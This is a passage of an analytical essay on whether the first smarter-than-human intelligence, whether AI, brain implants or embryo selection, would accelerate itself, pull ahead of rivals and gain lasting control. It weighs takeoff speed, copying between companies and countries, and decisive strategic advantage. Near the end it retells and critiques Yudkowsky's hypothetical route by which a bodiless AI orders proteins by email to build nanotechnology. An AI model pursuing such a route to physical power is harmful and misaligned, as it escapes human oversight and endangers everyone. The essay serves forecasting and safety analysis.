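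Even if Benson-Tilsen's figure of 50 points is right, the result could still be within the human range. A child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 100 would have one of 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches. One who would have had 130 would reach 180, and if the bell curve holds that far out, about 400 people alive today are at that level. Reaching Benson-Tilsen's target from an average start would require roughly twice the gain.

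### What parents can buy

Parents in the United States can already pay to have embryos selected for predicted intelligence. Nucleus offers this along with predictions of height and eye colour and screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (December 2026). *How to Make Superbabies* names Heliospect as the first company to offer selection specifically for enhancement and puts the gain from its service at 3 to 7 IQ points.

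The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, found that the company Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Neither body can ban the service. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that the dispute has exposed a divide among scientists. British law allows clinics to test embryos only for serious medical conditions.

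Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in many countries. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it in 2018 to try to make children resistant to HIV, and went to prison.

### More people near the top

No drug, form of brain stimulation or service on sale can raise anyone's intelligence beyond the human range, except perhaps by a few IQ points for someone already at the top of that range. Germline engineering and repeated embryo selection might do it one day. There is no clear biological reason why they couldn't, but they depend on techniques that don't yet work in humans and on predictions that nobody has been able to check.

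Modest gains could still produce many more exceptionally able people. If every child gained 7.2 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the number of people above 160 would rise almost sevenfold, because a small shift in a bell curve has a large effect at its edges. But few parents use IVF. If one child in a hundred came from the best of ten embryos, that number would rise by only about 6 percent.

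Average IQ scores also rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Whole populations gained as much in under three decades as Nucleus promises its customers, without any sign of an intelligence explosion. Psychologists disagree about how much of that rise was a real gain in intelligence, which weakens this evidence.

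More people near the top of the IQ range would probably speed up research, including genetics research, as premise 3 requires. Premise 4 is much harder to meet this way. Smarter geneticists could build better genetic scores for choosing embryos, but the IQ gain grows only with the square root of the variation a score predicts, and no score can predict more variation than genes account for. If genes account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect score would add 13 to 15 points, up from 7 with current scores. The cycle would then need some other kind of improvement to continue.

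Repeated genetic selection and editing could raise intelligence further than the other methods here, so they are the only ones that could support the full argument. Benson-Tilsen's case for them doesn't depend on a feedback cycle. He wants people who can solve the philosophical problems that he thinks stand in the way of safe AI, and a single generation of them might be enough for that.

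## Which technology comes first, and whether the order matters

In 1993 Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He thought AI researchers would have to figure out what people really are and then build all of that into machines. As a precedent, he cited A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on growing crystals.

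Most of the projects Vinge proposed needed no surgery. He wanted software that made human teams more effective, displays that let people apply their intuition to problems usually left to machines, and chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers. For some years such chess teams beat programs playing alone, but the programs are now so strong that a human partner seldom improves their moves.

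Vinge's argument went wrong because AI developers trained neural networks on an enormous amount of human writing without having to figure out what people are. The networks picked up many human abilities that nobody fully understands. Evolution did solve the hardest problems when it produced the human brain, but improving a brain is difficult without knowing how it works, and training a machine on what people have produced is much easier.

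The main reason to expect machines to end up ahead comes from Bostrom's 2014 article in The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He argued that the limits of information processing are far higher in machines than in a biological cortex, however much anyone enhances it. His claim was about which technology will end up ahead, while Vinge's was about which first step is easier, so they could both have been right. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom's book treats biological enhancement as likely to succeed through steady progress in existing techniques, while the path to AI is less clear. By 2010, Vinge's view was closer to Bostrom's. In his talk notes, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he wrote that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context, and that the human side of any network of people and computers is limited to a few billion people, while the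 machine side has far more room to grow.

### How the race looks in late 2026

When Bostrom's article appeared, it was still reasonable to think that enhanced humans might come first. He cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. An enhanced child born in 2015 would be 35 in 2050 and could have been doing research for a decade.

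AI is well ahead of implants and genetic methods. It is already beyond the human range in mathematics, and neither of the others is known to have taken anyone past that range in any kind of thinking. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026), an expert expects AI to surpass people in every area in roughly five years unless its course changes. A child conceived today would then be four. Five years may be much too short, but the child would still be at school even if AI took three times as long.

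Implants could arrive sooner, though the forecasts are mostly about better connections to computers. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* quotes Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, who expects a healthy person to get the company's implant within three or four years. Naomi Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that in a couple of years people will talk to their AIs mainly by thinking. She has joined Conduit, a start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. In her sketch of a working morning in 2027, she is confused by a chart's labels, and an AI agent redraws the chart. The agent supplies most of the added intelligence in that scene, and she could have had the same help by typing.

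Unless someone stops its development, AI will therefore very probably be the first technology to produce minds beyond the human range in nearly every kind of thinking.

### Fifty years of improvement

AI can also go through the feedback cycle far more often. Developers can train a new model in months, while a new implant takes years because its makers have to build hardware, operate on volunteers and run trials. Neuralink took more than seven years from its founding to its first patient, by the dates Vance gives. An enhanced child needs more than two decades to grow up and learn enough to help with the next improvement.

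Suppose that every cycle, in any of the three technologies, raises ability by 10 percent.

| Technology | Assumed length of a cycle | Cycles in 50 years | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 6 months | 100 | About 13,800-fold |
| Brain implants | 5 years | 10 | 2.6-fold |
| Enhanced children | 25 years | 2 | 1.21-fold |

The example assumes equal gains to make the effect of time easier to see. To keep up with AI, each generation of children would have to be about 117 times as able as the one before. AI could match the children by improving only 0.2 percent per cycle.

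AI can lose the advantage of its short improvement cycles if its gains shrink. If the first gain were 10 percent and each later gain were half the one before, as in Chalmers's example, a hundred cycles would raise ability by only about 21 percent. Two generations of children who each gained 10 percent would produce about the same increase. Short cycles are decisive only if the gains don't shrink like this, and the evidence on whether they do in AI research is mixed.

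Ten percent may also mean different things in different rows. If it refers to effective computing power, a 13,800-fold increase equals less than one and a half jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, each of which is about a thousandfold. That would be a large change, but far less than a 13,800-fold increase in intelligence.

There are some ways to speed up the slower technologies. Implant makers can send out new software without operating again. Repeated rounds of embryo selection, which *Iterated embryo selection* describes, would make each child's gain larger, but the child would still have to grow up before she could improve the method. Ordinary scientists could keep improving it in the meantime, but that would be normal research, without contributions from the enhanced children. Ord's theorem also requires the length of each cycle to shrink towards zero for runaway growth, which is impossible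 if every cycle includes a childhood.

### When one technology speeds up another

Progress in one technology often helps another. Vinge expected advances in AI to be useful for intelligence amplification, and vice versa. *What is the Singularity?* describes several feedback loops, including one in which biologically augmented humans work on an AI project. Bostrom also expected human enhancement to help AI research, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science.

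AI already helps research on brain-computer interfaces. Conduit's model uses what it has learned about language to guess what a user means from vague signals, much as speech implants use software to turn likely sounds into words. AI could also speed up implant design and genetic research, although patients would still need time to recover and children to grow.

How much enhanced humans could hasten AI depends on how far away AI is. Suppose that a group of enhanced children will start work in 25 years and double the pace of AI research. If AI would otherwise have taken 50 years, they do the second half of the work in 12.5 years, and AI arrives after 37.5 years. If it would have taken 30 years, they bring it forward by 2.5 years. If it would have taken less than 25 years, they make no difference.

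These interactions weaken the claim that whichever technology comes first wins. If people with brain implants built a superintelligent AI ten years earlier than anyone else could have, the AI would soon outdo them at everything, so implants would have come first without winning.

*What is the Singularity?* compares the first technology to produce smarter-than-human minds with the first self-replicating chemical, which gave rise to life on Earth. The comparison is good for showing that one beginning is enough but poor for showing that the first arrival wins, because the chemical's descendants presumably replaced it long ago. Vinge's precedent has the same problem, because if life did begin as an adjunct to crystals, the adjunct took over while the crystals stayed as they were.

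The first technology could still win if its users blocked the second or kept control of it. In his 2010 notes, Vinge compared the coming era with the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, and asked whether the "first-movers" would prevent other kinds of mind from developing. He counted humans and their near-term enhancements as one kind of first mover, able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. Whether they used that influence to stop a rival technology would be a political choice. Higher intelligence might help them choose more wisely, but it would not determine what they chose, and some enhanced people would probably want to build the AI.

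If AI came first, it might help scientists enhance people later. But Bostrom thinks biological intelligence has lower limits than machine intelligence, so on his view those people would never catch up. Machines would therefore end up ahead in either order, unless someone stopped them. The order matters mainly because it affects who designs the machines and how well they do it.

### Smarter people before smarter machines

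Bostrom thought it would be better to enhance people first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, even though he expected this to bring machine superintelligence somewhat sooner. He was willing to give up some time so that more competent people would be in charge of the transition. A commenter on *SRG 4* objected that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas. That is possible, but Bostrom's preference seems reasonable if the main danger is that people will make mistakes they are not clever enough to notice. It seems worse if the danger comes mostly from competition, because clever rivals can race each other too.

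In 2023 Yudkowsky said that a sane planet would shut down AI development, except for AI trained purely on biology, and work on enhancing human intelligence. He argued that making people smarter has a chance of going right because it starts from minds very similar to ours, many of which are already kind. He admitted that selecting for one trait changes others, as animal breeders know. He also doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people, and suggested quicker methods for adults, such as using brain scans to train them out of rationalising. He called all of these "Hail Mary passes", after the desperate long throw in American football.

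His position has not softened. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he would consider his book with Soares a success only if it contributed to an effective international treaty to shut AI down, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. His institute, MIRI (2026), wrote in May that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

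The plan needs a halt long enough for a generation of children to grow up, which would have to restrict research as well as hardware. If governments limited only the number of computers, researchers could still find better algorithms. At the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same computers could do 243 times as much after five years, though progress would probably be slower with fewer computers for experiments.

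The sceptical LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* argues that genetic enhancement is too slow and that a person with an IQ of 200 probably could not control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. No test defines an IQ of 2,000, but the worry makes sense without the number. It applies more to plans for people to keep up with machines than to Yudkowsky's plan, in which the enhanced people would do their work before any such AI existed. The post's objection to brain-computer interfaces is harder to answer. If engineers could connect neurons to silicon that did useful thinking, they could use the same silicon to build a superintelligence with no person attached. Developing the interface without the AI would therefore require extremely tight control over the technology.

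### Merging with machines

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both argued that people should merge with AI, so that neither comes first. Musk compared humanity's prospects with those of other apes, which survive in small habitats and zoos because one species became much smarter. Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* quotes his hope that Neuralink would create a "symbiosis" with AI and a "democratization of intelligence". *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat* (Ma, 2024) reports that in August 2024 he still described this as the company's long-term goal, to be reached by increasing how much a person can communicate. According to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026), he said in June 2026 that Neuralink could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities".

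Altman argued in a 2017 blog post that humans could either merge successfully with machines or be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further role. Musk had long used the same phrase as a warning, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thinks serving as a bootloader could count as success if superintelligence spreads beyond Earth. If that is right, his idea of a good outcome no longer requires a merger.

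If a human merges with a computer, only the computer half improves quickly. Vinge's 2010 notes paraphrase the writer David Brin, who imagined the computer supplying ever more processing power while the human supplied desires and goals. After enough half-yearly upgrades, the computer would do almost all the thinking. The human would then be in much the same position as someone giving an AI spoken instructions, and would have the same problem of making sure it follows them.

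Altman now puts more emphasis on limiting AI. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

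This proposal gives human enhancement a new role, since smarter people would be allowed smarter machines. The effect would be small for decades because every known method of improving human abilities is slow, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the safety methods. OpenAI suggests measuring AI progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but it is not obvious that this score allows a comparison with people. Altman and Brockman also did not set the first limit or say who would check that companies obeyed it.

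### Who would get to be smarter

Vinge had hoped that amplifying humans would be a clearly safer route, but he concluded that it was not. He wrote in 1993 that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly. He thought that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. Yudkowsky believes nearly the opposite, that a human starting point is the best thing about enhancement.

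One reason to prefer enhancing humans first is that we know far more about what humans want than about what a new kind of machine would want. But people are fairly safe to live among partly because no one is enormously more able than everyone else, and enhancing a few of them would remove that protection. In 2010 Vinge wrote that suddenly and extremely amplifying human intelligence would not be especially safe, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that amplification could also happen gradually. Gradual change would give more people time to get the same improvements, but would also make enhanced humans less likely to arrive before AI.

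Other critics doubt that most people would ever get enhancements. Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that the technology billionaires who hope to upload their minds would never let the masses join them, and cites the bunkers and gated communities of the rich as evidence. This evidence shows that some billionaires want to live apart from other people, but companies usually make more money by selling a technology widely, as they did with mobile phones. The objection is stronger for the early years, when an enhancement is scarce and expensive, and those years matter most if being first is decisive.

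## Whether the leader would pull away or be copied

Companies seldom keep a technical lead for long. Competitors buy the new product, take it apart and hire some of the people who made it, and within a few years several firms sell something similar. According to premise 5 of the argument, whoever had the first smarter-than-human intelligence would instead pull away from everyone else.

### Takeoff speed and the gap between rivals

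Bostrom expects an exception because of timing. In his 2014 book, he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would be enough for complete world domination. To judge whether a project would gain one, he compared the usual gap between a leading project and the next with the length of the takeoff, the period in which the project's AI rises from about human ability to far beyond it. Katja Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to that chapter of the book, that the gap in his historical examples was between a few months and a few years.

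If a takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes long before the rival starts. If it lasts ten years, the rival starts when the leader has barely begun, and others probably join them. The outcome of a takeoff lasting about a year is harder to predict, because the rival would be halfway through when the leader finished but could still be far behind in ability if most of the progress came near the end.

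Copying takes time too. Bostrom thought that even a project that watched the leader closely might need months to change its approach. A reader of Grace's guide objected that a rival who had the leader's code could simply run it. Another reader replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. Such delays would protect a leader if the takeoff lasted a week, but not if it lasted several years.

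Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite case in the same guide. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a coalition. An invention is worth more when more people use it, so a small group normally sells or leases it. To outcompete everyone else instead, the group would need a technology good enough to make up for its small size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. But a company that spent $200 billion a year would need a 50-fold increase to produce as much.

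### What a three-month lead is worth

The same lead in time can mean a small or an enormous lead in ability. Suppose two companies follow identical paths, one three months behind the other. If ability doubles every six months, the leader will be 2^(3/6), or about 1.41, times as able as its rival however long the race lasts.

Now suppose that ability grows as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date when the formula reaches infinity. The growth equation gives this result when *r* is 2. With time measured in months, a rival three months behind has an ability of 1/(*T* + 3 − *t*). When *m* months remain before *T*, the leader is therefore 1 + 3/*m* times as able as the rival. If the rival can copy everything the leader could do a month earlier, the leader is only 1 + 1/*m* times as able.

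| Time left before *T* | Leader's ability relative to rival's, no copying | With copying after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1 month | 4 | 2 |
| ¼ month | 13 | 5 |

The rival does not fall further behind in time in either column. Without copying, it always reaches the leader's present level in three months, but the leader makes more progress in each successive three months. With copying, the gap depends on how long copying takes, and the leader's original head start no longer matters.

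With slower growth, the leader's relative advantage shrinks over time. If ability rose with the square of the time since each company started, the leader would be 1.78 times as able as its rival after one year and only 1.11 times as able after five. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on premise 4, that the cycle accelerates, which is still uncertain for AI.

Ord warns that self-improvement could make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. But if generation times cannot shrink to zero, as he expects, the gap cannot widen forever. If ability ends up doubling every month, for example, a system with a three-month lead will stay eight times as capable as its rival. Once the leader approaches a ceiling, the rival catches up, so the leader's best opportunity comes in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

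These figures can be compared with Christiano's. If productivity rises in line with ability, a company with a three-month lead is 50 times as productive as its rivals when ability doubles about every 16 days. For it to be 10,000 times as productive, ability would have to double about once a week. That is very fast for any process that includes training large models, but with a one-year lead, doubling about every two months would be enough for the 50-fold advantage.

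### Many small insights or a few large ones

Six years before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the same question in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter most industries and dominate them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

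The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up among a large community of makers and users.

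Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's feedback cycle was too weak. A better text editor saves a programmer some time but doesn't make her better at thinking, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. He expected intelligence to depend mostly on architecture and deep insights, so one project might find what it needed without a large community. He thought its AI would improve itself very quickly after a certain point, but said his argument would still hold if this took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

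Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what makes a contest unequal. Hanson listed factors that make results less equal, such as differences in resources, a few crucial design choices, and whether past wins help someone win again. He also listed factors that make them more equal, such as leaks, shared standards and trade between competitors. The origin of life left no trace of any rival form, and Hanson thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes mainly because information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

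The disagreement was largely about whether AI projects could use one another's discoveries. Yudkowsky thought they could not, because the AI designs of 2008 had little in common and he expected an improvement to one to be very hard to transfer to another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as car and computer designs had, and sharing to become easier.

Hanson was right on this point. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which judged the debate some 15 years later, calls him the clear winner. Nearly everyone now uses neural networks, and most use a single design, the transformer, so an improvement for language often helps with images and speech too. Engineers can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their internal numbers. The same review finds that Yudkowsky underestimated how much computing power AI would need. He had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run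 on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. A project that needs a data centre is slower to expand and harder to hide than one that runs on a desktop computer.

Hanson's other forecasts did less well. He had high hopes for Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand, and Yudkowsky correctly dismissed it. According to AI Impacts, a research group that interviewed him, Hanson later put human-level AI at least a century away. He also argued that progress is seldom "lumpy", meaning that it seldom comes from a few big discoveries, because citations in every academic field are spread over many papers. But citations are only a rough measure of how much a discovery achieves, and the transformer was arguably a big one. It still gave Google no lasting lead, because Google's researchers published it in 2017 and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

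Standard designs make copying easier for anyone who learns what to copy, but a leader can still keep its methods secret. Hanson's success in the debate is therefore weaker evidence about a future in which the leading companies do so.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage by keeping its advances to itself, even in a slow takeoff, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a 30-year lead would have been enough to take over the world during or after the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times that speed, he reasoned, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

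Kokotajlo later concluded in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument was wrong, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and both companies find ten ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If both start to find 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. It would need a lead of 300 ideas to stay three years ahead.

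Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader makes only a tenth of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gains a little more distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

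His correction greatly weakens the original argument. Faster progress shortens the lead a company needs, but it also shortens the lead the company has. If both fall tenfold, the company is no closer to domination than before. One reader of the review suggested that a company's ability to dominate might depend on its lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible. In that case, a leader could still become dangerous while its lead in time was shrinking.

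Whether the leader pulls away, then, depends on how much of the progress is its own. Kokotajlo still thought that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He did not derive that figure, but a larger share plausibly makes such an advantage more likely, since a company that makes most of its own progress has less to lose when others share theirs.

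A company that hoards its improvements could also protect its lead over one rival and still fall behind a group that cooperates. Burtsev uses his model to compare a group of secretive AI companies with a group that shares its improvements. In the secretive group, the leader can just about sustain its own feedback cycle, and the gap between the companies gradually widens. No company in the sharing group could sustain a cycle alone, and each puts in 20 percent less effort. Yet the sharing group goes from broad competence to far greater ability in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the secretive one. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not a forecast.

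### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country has more resources than a company and more power to keep secrets from leaking. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether one country could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots let an economy turn output into more labour, growth might speed up as the economy got larger, and the larger economy would pull away.

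His equation has the same form as the example of the three-month lead. If two self-contained economies have sizes 60 and 40, and the constant is set so that the larger reaches infinite size in ten years, the smaller would get there in 15.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

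Real economies trade, so a country with a quarter of world output could not do this alone. The other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country, or a bloc of allies, needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much. He thinks the United States might reach about 70 percent by itself if AI raised its position as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's.

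No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on specialised firms in several countries. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, but he argues that the leader could withdraw gradually or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. That is reasonable if growth is extremely fast, because the lost output would soon return, but a government would have to accept a definite loss in return for growth that is only forecast.

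Davidson's most convincing objection, in his view, is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that others had developed. AI could spread in much the same way. An American AI would be most valuable when it worked with factories, machines and workers, and most of those are abroad. It might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more. Washington could forbid such sales, but that would make the United States poorer and anger companies competing for the business. Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, perhaps by a bloc that wanted to exclude authoritarian states.

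A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay argues that secrets will be much easier to keep once AIs do the research, because no human employee will know anything worth leaking and no human spy can join a company that consists of AIs in a data centre. This would greatly weaken Hanson's point about leaks, but only once people are no longer involved in the research. Even then, a thief who copied the AI itself would get the whole research staff.

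Davidson considers it unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", that one company could do the same. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery would pass that in nine months if the machinery doubled every month. Davidson had estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after human-level AI, and at that pace the same growth would take nearly nine years. He now thinks faster growth is more likely, because the company would build its machinery after a rapid improvement in software.

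### Rivals in 2025 and 2026

The leading American AI companies are close together in capability. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, is about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. The timing suggests that neither company was far ahead in this kind of mathematics, though either could have finished earlier and waited to release its proof. OpenAI had also recently announced a major result on the local smoothing conjecture, and Anthropic had announced one on the Riemann hypothesis.

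The two proofs are poor evidence of copying, since both companies could have found their proofs independently with similar methods and a great deal of computing power. Independent discovery may be worse for a leader than being copied, because security measures that can stop spies cannot prevent a competitor from having the same idea.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make it easier for followers to copy. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the strongest models on sale. Anyone with enough computers can use them to get a fairly recent level of ability, so an AI company cannot keep such a level to itself for long. But a lead of some months would become much more valuable if growth accelerated, and the followers' success so far is weak evidence that they could keep up then.

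Followers can learn from a leader's products without seeing its code. Davidson points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, by copying and improving on training techniques from American companies. OpenAI had made this easier just by announcing its o1 model with a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing power to answer. A company that sells access to its AI also lets rivals train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. The leader can restrict access, but then it loses customers, as Christiano's argument implies. Distillation can pass on the abilities of a model on sale, but it gives followers no direct access to the better model that the leader is still testing.

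The leading companies have better models that they have not released. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. Comparisons of public models can therefore understate a leader's advantage, or overstate it if the company that seems to be behind has the better unreleased model. When a company publishes such results, rivals also learn that an AI can solve the problem.

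Computing power is much harder to copy than an idea. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The comparison covers only two sites, but it suggests a large difference in what each country can build. Chinese companies have made up for some of the difference by using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, but a new American rule restricts that access. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access entirely.

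This evidence fits a lead for the United States over China better than a lead for any one American company over the others. American companies buy chips from many of the same suppliers and recruit from the same pool of researchers, and export rules do not favor one over another. In the exchange quoted in Kokotajlo's review, even Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead of the others technologically, and he doubted this only for smaller groups such as corporations. Still, nobody outside the companies can rule out that one of them has a feedback cycle about to open a much wider gap.

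### Copying implants and genetic methods

A rival could copy a brain implant by buying one and taking it apart, and much of the information it needed would be in patents and published trials. It would then have to set up a factory, train surgeons and run its own trials, which takes years. Decoding software could spread much faster if someone leaked it, but users would still have to practise with the device, and no company can copy the results of that practice from one brain to another. But the leader would face the same delays with every new version. If each generation of implants took five years, a rival one year behind would never be a full generation behind.

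Genetic methods are easy to copy in principle, since a polygenic score fits on a memory stick and clinics in many countries already perform IVF. But the children take years to grow up. If one country began enhancing children three years before another, its first enhanced adults would arrive three years earlier, and neither country could make the children grow up faster. With equally good methods, the lead would stay at three years, which is short compared with a generation of about 25 years. The follower could also try to recruit the leader's enhanced adults, who could move abroad as other scientists do.

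Either technology would be hard to develop in secret. According to Grace, Bostrom expected that only AI might let a small project reach superintelligence, and that the other routes would probably need large projects, which are easier to monitor. A programme of surgery or enhanced births would involve thousands of patients or parents, and rivals would have years to notice it and start their own.

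## Whether a lead would give lasting control

Premise 6, that the leader's advantage becomes lasting control, combines two claims. The first is that a far more intelligent mind, or whoever owned it, could gain power over everyone else. The second is that the mind or its owner could then keep that power, which many conquerors have failed to do.

### From protein folding to nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's 2007 story about protein folding describes how an AI without a body might gain physical power. The AI learns to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, then emails an order for proteins to a company that delivers them by courier. The proteins assemble themselves into a biological machine that builds a second machine, which builds a third, and within days the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky called the story hypothetical, and it does not mention the person who would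 have to open the parcel.

DeepMind's success in predicting protein structures in 2020 completed most of the first step. Finding a new protein that does a chosen job, the second step, did not follow directly because it is a different problem from predicting the shape of a known protein. Researchers have since used AI to design new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and laboratory tests have confirmed that some of the designs work.

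A low success rate can be enough to find one working design, but it is a bigger obstacle to building a machine whose many parts must work together. If each design has an independent 10 percent chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that works. But if a machine needed just five new parts, each with a 10 percent chance, all five would work at the first attempt only once in 100,000 tries. Its builders would instead have to test and correct each part and then the whole assembly, making and measuring real proteins in every round. If the success rate were 90 percent per part, all five would work at the first attempt 59 percent of the time.

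A timetable of a few days assumes that designs almost always work without being tested first. Today's protein designers still need laboratory tests to learn which proteins stick to a target, and sticking to a target is a much simpler job than building something. A superintelligence might not need these tests if it could work out enough from existing data.

### Slow experiments, factories and institutions

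*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy gradually, because companies have to turn new abilities into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Many of the limits on an AI's power therefore lie outside the AI, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. The essay distinguishes an AI's capability from its power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations.

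Narayanan gave two examples of delays in benefiting from new technology in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric generators, they gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories around assembly lines and changed how they trained and hired workers. New medical treatments often need trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computation in a laboratory can replace those trials.

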